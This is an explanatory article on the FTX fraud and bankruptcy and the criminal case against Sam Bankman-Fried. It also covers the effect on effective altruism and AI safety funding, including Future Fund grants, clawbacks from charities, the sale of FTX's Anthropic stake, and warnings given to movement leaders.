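# The FTX collapse and its consequences for effective altruism and AI safety funding

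## The fraud, the bankruptcy and the criminal case

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, a company through which customers bought, sold and stored digital currencies such as bitcoin. Sam Bankman-Fried founded it in 2019 and ran it until November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy within days. Billions of dollars in deposits had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had founded in 2017 and still controlled, and Alameda had spent the money. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

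The failure mattered outside finance because Bankman-Fried had said he was making money to give it away. He was the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then acts on the answer. Some of its members practise earning to give, which means choosing a high-paying career in order to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street in 2014, after a physics degree at MIT, and gave away about half his salary. In late 2017 he worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, while setting up Alameda. He also gave to longtermist causes. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and it motivates much of the funding for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced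 AI. FTX money paid for the Future Fund, which made longtermist grants, and for a large early stake in the AI company Anthropic.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

The balance an exchange shows a customer amounts to a promise that it holds the customer's money or coins and will return them on request. Banks make a looser promise because they lend deposits out, but they are subject to capital rules and their deposits are insured. Under FTX's terms of service, customers kept title to their coins and FTX could not lend those coins out. The exception was margin trading, in which customers who opted in could lend to and borrow from one another against collateral.

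Alameda was FTX's largest customer and also its main market maker, meaning it stood ready to buy and sell so that other traders could always find someone to deal with. According to *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeals court opinion that upheld the conviction, FTX gave Alameda a substantial credit line in return. Market makers often get credit, but Alameda got considerably more than that, in two ways.

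Alameda received some FTX customers' money through bank deposits. In its early days FTX had no bank account of its own, so customers who wanted to deposit dollars wired them to Alameda's accounts. FTX credited the customers' balances as if it had received the dollars, but Alameda kept and spent them. FTX's systems recorded this debt outside Alameda's main trading account, so someone looking only at that account would have missed it. By the autumn of 2022 the debt was about $8 billion.

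Alameda's other route to customer money was through FTX's software. An ordinary customer trading with borrowed money had to post collateral, and if the collateral lost too much value, the system automatically sold the customer's positions. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote "special privileges" into the code for Alameda. Alameda could run a negative balance without posting collateral, and its $65 billion credit line was effectively unlimited, at about four times the $16 billion in customer assets that FTX reportedly held when it failed. This let Alameda withdraw coins that other people had deposited, with the withdrawals recorded as a negative balance on its account.

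Outsiders had little reason to notice while prices rose, but then the market fell. Alameda's net asset value (what it owned less what it owed) had topped $40 billion in late 2021. In June 2022, according to Parker, it was down to about $10 billion, and Alameda's lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, by then Alameda's chief executive, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money, and to send one lender a false balance sheet so that it would lend more. Other customer money went into investments, property and political donations.

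### Illiquid or insolvent

Bankman-Fried has maintained ever since that FTX had enough assets and only ran out of cash. Judging that claim requires looking at FTT, a token FTX created. Holders got discounts on trading fees, and FTX supported the token's price by spending part of its revenue to buy it back. Alameda held a large amount of FTT.

A hypothetical exchange owes its customers $10 million. It issues 1.1 million of its own tokens, sells 100,000 at $8 each, and values the remaining million at the same price in its books. The table compares this exchange, before and after people lose confidence in it, with a second exchange that has no token and has put most of its money into sound loans due in two years.

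| $ million | Own token at quoted price | Own token at zero | No token, slow loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Own token | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans due in two years | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total assets** | **13** | **5** | **12** |
| Owed to customers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Assets less debts** | **+3** | **−5** | **+2** |

Suppose customers ask for $6 million in one morning. Neither exchange can pay, because each has $3 million in cash. The one with the slow loans is illiquid, meaning it cannot pay today but owns more than it owes. A lender who understood its books could safely lend it the cash it needs. The exchange with the worthless token is insolvent because it owes more than it has, and a loan would only postpone the loss.

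On paper, the exchange in the first column has $3 million to spare. But the $8 million figure values its tokens at the price a few buyers paid for a small number of them, and trying to sell the other million tokens would push the price down long before they were all sold. Worse, the token has value only while people trust the exchange, so it loses that value just when the exchange needs to sell it.

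In a November 2025 post, Bankman-Fried defined solvency as having more assets than liabilities. Molly White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* treats this as a definition he invented, which seems a little unfair, because US bankruptcy law uses nearly the same test for most companies. However, the law requires "a fair valuation" of the assets, and this is the weak point in his argument. FTX issued the FTT token and its sister firm counted it as an asset, so the two companies together were counting a token they had created themselves.

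### From the CoinDesk report to the filing

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk described an Alameda balance sheet from the end of June. The balance sheet listed $14.6 billion in assets, including about $5.8 billion in FTT, and some $8 billion in liabilities. Without the FTT, the assets barely covered the listed liabilities.

Binance, the largest rival exchange, had received about $529 million worth of FTT when it sold its shares in FTX the year before. On 6 November its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, announced that Binance would sell the FTT it held. So little FTT was traded that a sale of this size was bound to move the price, and customers began pulling their money out of FTX. During the run Bankman-Fried posted on Twitter, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." On 8 November FTX stopped paying withdrawals, and Zhao announced a non-binding agreement to buy the company. FTT lost 80 per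 cent of its value that day. Binance backed out on 9 November, citing investigations into FTX and reports that it had mishandled customers' funds. On 11 November Bankman-Fried resigned, and FTX, Alameda and more than 130 related companies filed for bankruptcy. John Ray, who had overseen the recovery of assets for creditors of the energy company Enron, took over the bankrupt companies. Under their new management these companies became known as the FTX estate, which gathers assets to repay customers and other creditors.

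Bankman-Fried later testified that he believed the tweet was true when he sent it, because Alameda's assets still exceeded its debts by about $10 billion, even counting the $8 billion it owed FTX. He said he deleted the tweet once the crash had reduced that surplus to just above zero. This is a strange defence, because on his account a $10 billion surplus almost disappeared within days, as one would expect of a surplus made up largely of FTT and similar tokens. Whatever Alameda's other holdings might eventually have sold for, the customers' coins were gone. Ray later told the sentencing judge that FTX's main exchange held only 105 bitcoin when it filed for bankruptcy, though it owed customers nearly 100,000.

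### The trial

Police in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022. He agreed to extradition and spent the first half of 2023 on bail at his parents' house in California. Judge Lewis Kaplan then sent him to jail after concluding that he had probably tampered with witnesses, in part by giving a reporter some of Ellison's private writings.

The trial opened in Manhattan on 3 October 2023. Bankman-Fried faced seven counts, which AllSides' *Bankman-Fried Appeals Fraud Conviction and 25-Year Sentence* (2024) sorts by victim. Two were wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud against FTX's customers, and two were the same offences against Alameda's lenders. The other three were conspiracies to commit securities fraud against FTX's investors, commodities fraud, and money laundering.

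Much of the evidence came from close colleagues of Bankman-Fried who had already pleaded guilty. Besides Ellison and Wang, these included Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" to learn that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX, and had told him to backdate and falsify FTX's revenue figures. Witnesses awaiting their own sentences have an obvious motive to please the prosecution. Two other witnesses had not pleaded guilty to anything, though one of them, FTX's former general counsel Can Sun, testified under an agreement that prosecutors would not charge him. Sun said that Bankman-Fried had asked him to come up with legal justifications for the missing money, and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts supported none of them. The other, former Alameda engineer Christian Drappi, testified about a staff meeting that someone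 had secretly recorded as the companies were collapsing. At the meeting, Ellison told staff that Alameda had repaid its loans with FTX customers' deposits and that Bankman-Fried knew. When asked who had made the decision, she said Sam had. She had no plea deal then, which makes the recording harder to dismiss than her testimony a year later.

Bankman-Fried testified that he had not defrauded anyone and that FTX failed because of mistakes, the biggest being that it had no risk management team. He said Alameda's special privileges came from a request for something that would stop the software from liquidating Alameda by accident, and that he had not known how the engineers carried it out. He also said he had assumed Alameda was either holding the dollars wired to its accounts or passing them on, and that he learned of the $8 billion debt only in the autumn of 2022. Former colleagues testifying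 for the prosecution conceded that he might not have known exactly how FTX processed those deposits. That leaves some doubt about the early years, but it does little to support his defense for the summer of 2022, when, if Ellison told the truth, he was choosing to pay lenders with customers' money.

The jury found Sam Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts on 2 November 2023. Prosecutors then dropped a planned second trial on further charges, including bribery and bank fraud.

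### The sentences

On 28 March 2024 Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and three years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 40 to 50 years, and the defence for no more than six and a half. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the stand. According to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026), Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. He also ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11.02 billion, roughly the sum of those losses.

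The cooperating witnesses received much lighter sentences. Ellison pleaded guilty to seven counts in December 2022, and Kaplan sentenced her to two years in prison in September 2024, after praising her cooperation at length. Wang pleaded guilty to four counts in December 2022 and Singh to six in February 2023. Kaplan sent neither to prison. A fourth executive, Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to campaign finance and money-transmission offences. He did not testify at the trial and was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison.

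### Did anybody lose?

By the time of the sentencing, the estate expected to repay customers in full, and Bankman-Fried's supporters concluded that there had been no real loss. But whether the repayment would be full depends on how customers' losses are calculated.

US bankruptcy law values each claim in dollars as of the day of the filing. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the market and during a panic that FTX had set off, so the estate valued a bitcoin at about $16,900. Under the plan that the bankruptcy court approved in October 2024, customers and other creditors with claims of up to $50,000, about 98 per cent of all creditors, were to get roughly 119 per cent of the value of their claims in cash. Creditors with larger claims were to get the full value plus interest, in instalments.

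A customer who had left one bitcoin on FTX received around $20,000. When the first payments went out in February 2025, a bitcoin cost about $95,000, so that money bought roughly a fifth of one. A customer who had held dollars got back the whole balance with a decent return, but lost the use of the money for more than two years. "Customers were repaid" is therefore a fair description of what happened to customers who held dollars, but not to those who held bitcoin. FTX's shareholders stood to recover only a small part of their investment.

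By the same arithmetic, most of the estate's apparent surplus seems to come from the rule that fixed FTX's debts in dollars, so it is weak evidence that FTX was solvent all along. In May 2024 the estate expected to have up to about $16 billion to distribute against roughly $11 billion in claims. The claims were still valued at November 2022 prices, while the assets, including the Anthropic shares, had risen with the market. FTX owed its customers nearly 100,000 bitcoin, worth $1.7 billion at the filing price and about $9.5 billion at the February 2025 price. The difference of nearly $8 billion is larger than the whole surplus, and it counts only bitcoin. The comparison is rough, because the estate sold many assets early and might have had more to distribute if it had waited.

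At sentencing, Judge Kaplan made clear that repaying the stolen money would not have earned Bankman-Fried a lighter sentence. He compared him to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and expects leniency because he can pay it back.

### The appeal

The appeal also centred on loss. Before the trial, Kaplan had ruled that whether Bankman-Fried meant to repay was "immaterial as a matter of law", and he excluded evidence of the investments' later value. The defence argued that these rulings had stopped Bankman-Fried from telling the jury the whole story. It pointed to the $500 million he had put into Anthropic, a stake it said would come to be worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, Courthouse News reported.

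The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the appeal on 12 June 2026, applying a rule from the Supreme Court's decision in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). In that case, a contractor had won public painting jobs in Philadelphia by lying about a supplier, and then did the work. The justices held that a person who uses a material lie to get someone's money commits fraud even without meaning to leave the victim poorer. Parker, writing for a panel of three judges, concluded that the fraud on FTX's customers was complete when their money moved to Alameda, even if Bankman-Fried sincerely believed he could return it. He called what happened to the assets afterwards "irrelevant".

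That settles the legal question, including the argument that Bankman-Fried meant to repay the money, but Parker answered one complaint less fully. The defence said that prosecutors had told the jury the money was gone for good, while the judge barred Bankman-Fried from proving otherwise. Parker assumed, without deciding, that this was an error, but held that it made no difference because the evidence of guilt was overwhelming. He also noted that Bankman-Fried had told the jury he believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts. Given the recording, the code and the false balance sheets, it is hard to imagine that the excluded evidence would have changed the verdict, though the defence did have a real grievance about fairness.

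Bankman-Fried's other arguments on appeal were less successful. He had wanted to testify that FTX's lawyers were involved in several of the arrangements at issue, and Kaplan first made him give that testimony without the jury present. In it, he admitted that he had never told the lawyers that the loans they drew up for him and other executives came from customers' money. Kaplan let the jury hear only about the lawyers' part in the company's document retention policies, and the appeals court upheld that decision. Bankman-Fried also argued that Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's law firm, had worked so closely with prosecutors that it should count as part of their team, with the same duty to hand over evidence helpful to the defense. The court disagreed, noting that the firm had no part in presenting the case to the grand jury and did not directly take part in witness interviews, and that the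 estate had given Bankman-Fried about a million documents.

The forfeiture was the only part of the judgment that looked vulnerable. At the November 2025 hearing, the judges suggested that $11 billion might be unconstitutionally large, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*. They later upheld it. Parker conceded that the amount was very large for a case in which many victims may be fully repaid, but Congress tied forfeiture to what the offender took in, not to the victims' final losses. Bankman-Fried's inability to ever pay the amount was not enough to overturn it either.

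### Since the ruling

By then, Bankman-Fried had already lost his own motion for a new trial, which he filed earlier in 2026, claiming new evidence. He later asked to withdraw it on the ground that Kaplan would not decide it fairly. Kaplan refused the withdrawal and denied the motion on 28 April, as Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reported. Kaplan found that the evidence was not new and wrote that the motion looked like "one part of a plan to rescue his reputation" (quoted in Konnath, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried Loses Bid For New Trial In FTX Case*).

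In the week of the appeal ruling, Bankman-Fried applied to President Trump for a pardon. He asked for a "pardon after completion of sentence", which White points out would restore rights such as voting but would not release him any sooner. Trump has pardoned other crypto figures, including Zhao, but has sounded reluctant to pardon Bankman-Fried, and White doubts that the industry would welcome it if he did.

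In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* lists his two questions: whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial for this kind of fraud, and whether the "crushing fine" is constitutional. The petition appeared to be still pending in early December. The Court hears very few of the cases it is asked to take, and White, writing before Bankman-Fried filed, thought his chances were slim.

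## FTX money given to charities, politics and Anthropic, and what was recovered

While FTX was still taking deposits, its companies and executives made more than 1,200 charitable donations and spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2022 US elections. Bankman-Fried also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, for which FTX received shares. After the bankruptcy, the estate could sell those shares, but to recover a gift it had to persuade the recipient to return it or sue.

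### The Future Fund

Most of FTX's money for AI safety groups came through the Future Fund, part of the charity FTX Foundation. Bankman-Fried was the foundation's main donor, and Ellison, Wang and Singh also contributed. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had come from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest longtermist funder before and after FTX. His colleagues at the launch were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. At its launch, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could distribute as much as $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

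The fund's four staff couldn't carefully vet $1 billion of grants in ten months, so the fund tried to delegate much of the selection. Through regranting, it gave more than 100 outside individuals budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars from which to recommend grants. The staff checked these proposals mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. An open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants. The staff chose the remaining grants themselves. The results by June 2022, with rounded amounts, were as follows.

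| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| **All** | **262** | **$132 million** | **76** | **$20 million** |

AI accounted for 29 per cent of the grants but only 15 per cent of the money, less than effective altruism projects ($34 million) or work on pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million). The typical recipient was a person or a tiny project, and the 119 grants under $50,000 came to $2 million altogether. Most of the money went to a few dozen organisations, with 41 grants of at least $500,000 making up $109 million.

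By September the fund's announced total had passed $160 million. After the collapse, the New York Times reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 news item, attributes $500 million of this to the Anthropic investment and $30 million to money the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. About 94 per cent of the total was therefore a purchase of shares in one company. The $30 million is the better measure of what AI safety nonprofits stood to lose, and it is roughly consistent with the $20 million reported in June, given three more months of grantmaking and the inclusion of promises.

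### Promised, paid and spent

On 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy filing, the whole Future Fund team resigned. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. They offered to help grantees in a personal capacity but could no longer fund them.

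How this affected grantees depended on whether they had received their grants and whether they had spent the money. Those who had only been promised money now had a budget shortfall, and might have hired staff or turned down other jobs because of the promise, but they had nothing to return. Those who had received the money but not spent it could set it aside. Grantees who had already spent it were in the worst position, because the estate might demand money they no longer had.

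A different Bankman-Fried family foundation promised the newsroom ProPublica $5 million over three years and paid $1.6 million, which ProPublica decided to return, according to PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*. Counting the grant as a $5 million donation would report more than three times what was paid, and any list of announced grants may overstate giving in the same way.

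### How clawback works

In a clawback, a bankruptcy estate recovers money that the debtor paid out before the bankruptcy. The US Bankruptcy Code allows this on several grounds, each requiring different proof.

A preference is a payment on an existing debt that an insolvent company makes within 90 days before filing for bankruptcy (a year if the recipient is an insider), and that leaves the recipient better off than it would have been in the bankruptcy. If FTX paid a supplier's old invoice in October 2022, for example, the estate could take the money back and make the supplier file a claim like other creditors. Preference rules rarely apply to donations because FTX didn't owe the charities anything.

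The usual claim against a charity is that the gift was a fraudulent transfer, which does not require the charity to have been dishonest. The estate can recover a payment made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company made it with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Even without such intent, the estate can recover the payment as a "constructive fraudulent transfer" if the company was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for it. The estate can also use state laws, which often reach back four years.

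A recipient who acted in good faith has a defence, but only to the extent that it gave the company something in return. This puts charities in a weak position. A caterer who served lunch at FTX could use this defence because it provided a service for its payment. A charity that spent FTX's money on AI research may have done more good than the caterer, but it gave FTX nothing that would help pay its customers.

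Congress made an exception for charitable gifts in 1998, after bankruptcy trustees had sued churches to recover their members' donations. It protects gifts of up to 15 per cent of the donor's gross income for the year, or more if the donor had habitually given more. Two limits on the exception were serious problems for FTX's grantees. The donor must be a person, not a company, and under this part of the Code the exception does not protect gifts if the donor actually intended to cheat creditors.

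Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has argued that Congress should extend the exception to gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this wouldn't help where the donor was a fraudster, and that owners of a failing company would have a reason to give large sums to causes they liked. The reply seems right about the incentives, but without protection, small charities bear a risk that few of them could have assessed.

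A charity that received $1 million from an FTX company in March 2022 and had $300,000 left in November would still face a $1 million claim from the estate, because spending the money does not reduce the claim. If the charity spent $200,000 on lawyers and lost, the estate would win a $1 million judgment against a charity with only $100,000 left. Both sides therefore have reason to settle for about $300,000, or more if the charity has other assets or a rich supporter. If FTX had promised $1 million but paid only $300,000, the estate could have claimed no more than $300,000.

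The estate had until November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing, to sue recipients. A letter demanding money did not extend that deadline, but a signed agreement could. Most US recipients that the estate had not sued by then were no longer at risk of a lawsuit.

### What the charities gave back

Effective Ventures paid the most among the effective altruist groups. It was a pair of linked UK and US charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and other projects. In late 2023 it announced that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It said some of this money had originally come from FTX and the rest came from other donors who knew how it would be used. Saying so mattered for fundraising, because few people would give to a charity if they thought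 their donation would go to FTX's creditors. The UK charity was also facing a Charity Commission inquiry at the time.

Most recoveries happened without a lawsuit. The estate had collected about $70 million this way from more than 50 nonprofits by May 2024, according to a report by the bankruptcy's independent examiner. That total probably includes the money from Effective Ventures, which would be well over a third of it. The estate pursued the largest donations first and judged the smallest not worth pursuing, though many people who had received less than $50,000 still got letters.

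Stanford University agreed to return all its FTX gifts, reportedly $5.5 million (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on threats to humanity's survival, returned all its FTX money under a settlement. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided early on that its $1.25 million grant should go back to FTX's customers and creditors, and returned it in 2024, less legal and administrative expenses. In *Funding from FTX*, the center called its decision "particularly straightforward" because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters willing to replace it. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent theirs.

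FTX sent $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, between May and September 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for help in getting documents about the payments after the Center had refused to provide them, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. No outcome seems to have become public. The estate may have settled quietly or let a claim lapse at the deadline.

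The dispute with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) went to court. CFAR, a Berkeley nonprofit, runs workshops on reasoning and was the legal home of Lightcone, which operates the discussion site LessWrong. It at first resisted a subpoena, arguing that the gifts it received came from FTX's charitable arm, which was not in bankruptcy (Lever, 2023, *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena*). The estate sued on 13 May 2024. The docket also lists the FTX Foundation as a defendant (PacerMonitor, 2024, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*), so the estate evidently did not intend to let the foundation's separate status block its claim. In July CFAR asked the judge to dismiss the $5 million claim as "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*).

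Habryka's public reply disputed the amount as well. He said Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent almost all of it before the collapse on the work FTX meant to support. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had put up for a property purchase. The title company still held it, and Lightcone had never owned it. He said he had offered the estate about $700,000 of Lightcone's roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, and that the estate had refused without making a counter-offer. He also admitted that, on his lawyers' advice, he had ignored some of the estate's early messages, which he now thought was "kind of a mistake".

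Lightcone says the case settled for $1.7 million. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and an organisation linked to his grantmaking fund provided the money, largely as an advance on future donations. Lightcone put its legal fees at another 15 per cent of what FTX had given it, or around $600,000. Before its own legal costs, the estate got about 2.4 times what Habryka had offered, but only about 40 per cent of the grants, whereas Effective Ventures had repaid 100 per cent. Lightcone repaid a smaller share because it had spent the money and had fewer people who could help cover the claim. Nothing suggests that it knew more about the fraud or behaved worse than Effective Ventures.

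The estate kept pursuing charities for money after it forecast, in January 2024, that it would repay customers in full. Lawyers expected that forecast to weaken its claims, since a clawback is meant to benefit creditors who would otherwise not be repaid in full. But the forecast was not a guarantee, and it was based on the low coin prices of November 2022. Some disputes continued long after the suits against charities. In January 2026 a judge allowed a former employee, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, to direct $650,000 in bonus pay to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reported that the trust recovering money for creditors appealed.

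### Political money

Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million to US political campaigns and committees in the 2022 election cycle, mostly on the Democratic side. Salame spent about $20 million supporting Republicans, according to Fortune (2022). Bankman-Fried also provided nearly all the money for Protect Our Future, a political committee that presented itself as a champion of pandemic prevention.

The committee spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness. It spent more than $10 million backing him in the May 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. The spending became an issue in the race, and Flynn finished second with about 18 per cent of the vote, half the share of the winner, Andrea Salinas. It's hard to see how the spending benefited effective altruism.

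After the collapse, some politicians gave their FTX donations to charity. Congressman Jesús García, for example, gave $2,900 to a Chicago nonprofit. These gifts did nothing for FTX's customers, and the estate warned recipients that it could still demand the same money from them. The estate later sued several political groups. *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that in July 2025 it agreed to drop six suits over roughly $28.75 million. Most of that money had gone to Republican-aligned groups, according to Law360. Parties often drop a suit after settling, so the dismissals don't prove that the groups kept all the money.

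### The Anthropic shares

Anthropic announced in April 2022 that it had raised $580 million in a round led by Bankman-Fried, who invested about $500 million. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, dates the purchase to October 2021, so the deal may have begun months before the announcement. It puts the holding at 44.54 million shares, or about 13.56 per cent of the company, which implies a price of roughly $11 a share. The shares carried no votes, so Bankman-Fried gained no formal say over how Anthropic developed AI.

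The estate did not need to claw back the $500 million FTX had invested in Anthropic, because FTX had received shares that the estate could sell. In March 2024 it sold about two-thirds of them for $884 million. The buyers included Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the investment firms Fidelity and HOF Capital, and Bankman-Fried's old employer Jane Street, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried May Be The Best Venture Capitalist In Prison History* (2026). In June the estate sold the remaining 15 million or so shares for about $450 million. Both sales were at $30 a share, and together they raised $1.336 billion, about 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

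Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) values FTX's former stake at $43.28 billion on that day. At that price, 44.54 million shares would be worth only a tenth as much, so the figure appears to assume a ten-for-one stock split. Other estimates from the week of the listing support this reading, with values above $30 billion. On that basis, the shares were worth 32 times what the estate got for them and 87 times what FTX paid.

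EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) calculated the $117.6 billion figure by applying FTX's 7.84 per cent stake in 2024 to a possible company valuation of $1.5 trillion. This ignores dilution. Whenever Anthropic issued shares to new investors, existing holders kept the same number of shares but owned a smaller percentage of the company. FTX's stake had already shrunk from 13.56 to 7.84 per cent before the estate sold anything. An estimate based on the number of shares FTX held, rather than its percentage stake, avoids this problem.

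The estate sold 7.84 per cent of Anthropic for $1.336 billion in 2024, which implies a value of about $17 billion for the whole company. Anthropic was raising money at around $18 billion at the time, so the discount was modest for a big block of non-voting shares in a private company. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, goes too far in describing the 2024 prices as "firesale" ones.

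Critics have a better case on timing. The estate sold its last shares in June 2024, eight months before it paid any customers. By March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, more than three times the value implied by the sale, though dilution would have reduced that gain. And $43 billion would have covered the roughly $11 billion in claims almost four times over, leaving ample money to compensate customers who had wanted their bitcoin back.

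The estate's job was to pay creditors, and when it sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, nobody could know how much they would come to be worth. If it had kept them and the price had crashed, people who had already lost their savings once would have borne the loss. Creditors might not have received all of any gain, because shareholders normally come next once a bankrupt company has paid its debts with interest. The sale also gave the estate cash for its repayment plan, and Fortune (2025) listed it among the reasons the estate could repay more than it had first expected. The estate could have defended keeping a small part of the stake, but keeping most of it would have meant gambling with customers' money again.

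## Warnings, endorsements and the dispute over responsibility

After FTX failed, critics made four charges against the leaders of effective altruism: that they knew about the fraud, that they knew Bankman-Fried was dishonest and took his money anyway, that they praised him without checking, and that their ideas had encouraged him. The evidence for these charges differs a good deal, though people often treat them as one. Someone who did not know that FTX was spending deposits could still have ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried.

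### Knowledge of the fraud

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz finished in September 2023, after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing tens of thousands of messages and documents. According to Effective Ventures, Mintz found no evidence that any of the group's employees, project leaders or trustees, who included MacAskill and Beckstead, had known about the fraud.

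Effective Ventures never published the full findings, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. These are ordinary reasons, but outsiders have only a few sentences from the organisation under investigation. Effective Ventures also conceded that knowledge of crime was not the only concern, but did not say what Mintz had found about the other concerns.

Other evidence also suggests that effective altruists outside Bankman-Fried's inner circle did not know about the fraud. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill said that one person who had left Alameda early kept most of his life savings on FTX, and that staff close to the inner circle also had large sums there. People who knew where the deposits were going would have moved their money. Three executives who cooperated with prosecutors also had strong reasons to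 name others, but prosecutors charged nobody at the movement's charities. Some effective altruists did know, since Bankman-Fried, Ellison and Singh all belonged to the movement.

### The 2018 split at Alameda

Alameda was an effective altruist project from the start. Bankman-Fried's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of the early staff came from the movement, as did the early money. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Tallinn lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, a March 2023 investigation.

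Within months the firm was losing money, and its staff had no clear record of its trades. In early April 2018 the other four members of the management team called Bankman-Fried to a meeting, offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he refused. He refused the next day. The four left, along with about half of the 30 staff. In the document they had prepared for the meeting, which TIME obtained, they wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain" and accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results.

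Former staff disagree about what the split was mainly about. In *Going Infinite* (2023), Michael Lewis, a financial writer who spent much of 2022 around Bankman-Fried, describes how some $4 million in tokens went missing. Bankman-Fried put the chance of finding them at 80 per cent and wanted to count 80 per cent of them as still in hand. His colleagues thought investors would call that fraud if the tokens never turned up. The tokens were later found. Some readers have taken this dispute to be the cause of the split, but one of the managers who resigned, replying to such a reader under MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), reported checking the agenda for the meeting and finding no mention of it.

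The missing tokens probably matter less than the argument suggests. The managers had also written down that Bankman-Fried misled investors, and a jury later convicted him of conspiring to defraud investors in another company, FTX.

### What the leaders heard, and what they could have done

TIME reported that Mac Aulay and others took their complaints to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who later became co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Ben West, who spent about three months at Alameda and left in the split, thought the article never made its argument precise. West's *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023) tried to do that for it. Spelled out a little further, the argument is:

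1. Former Alameda staff knew damaging facts about Bankman-Fried.
2. Those facts predicted serious harm.
3. Effective altruist leaders heard about them.
4. The leaders could have acted on them and did too little, so they share responsibility for what happened.

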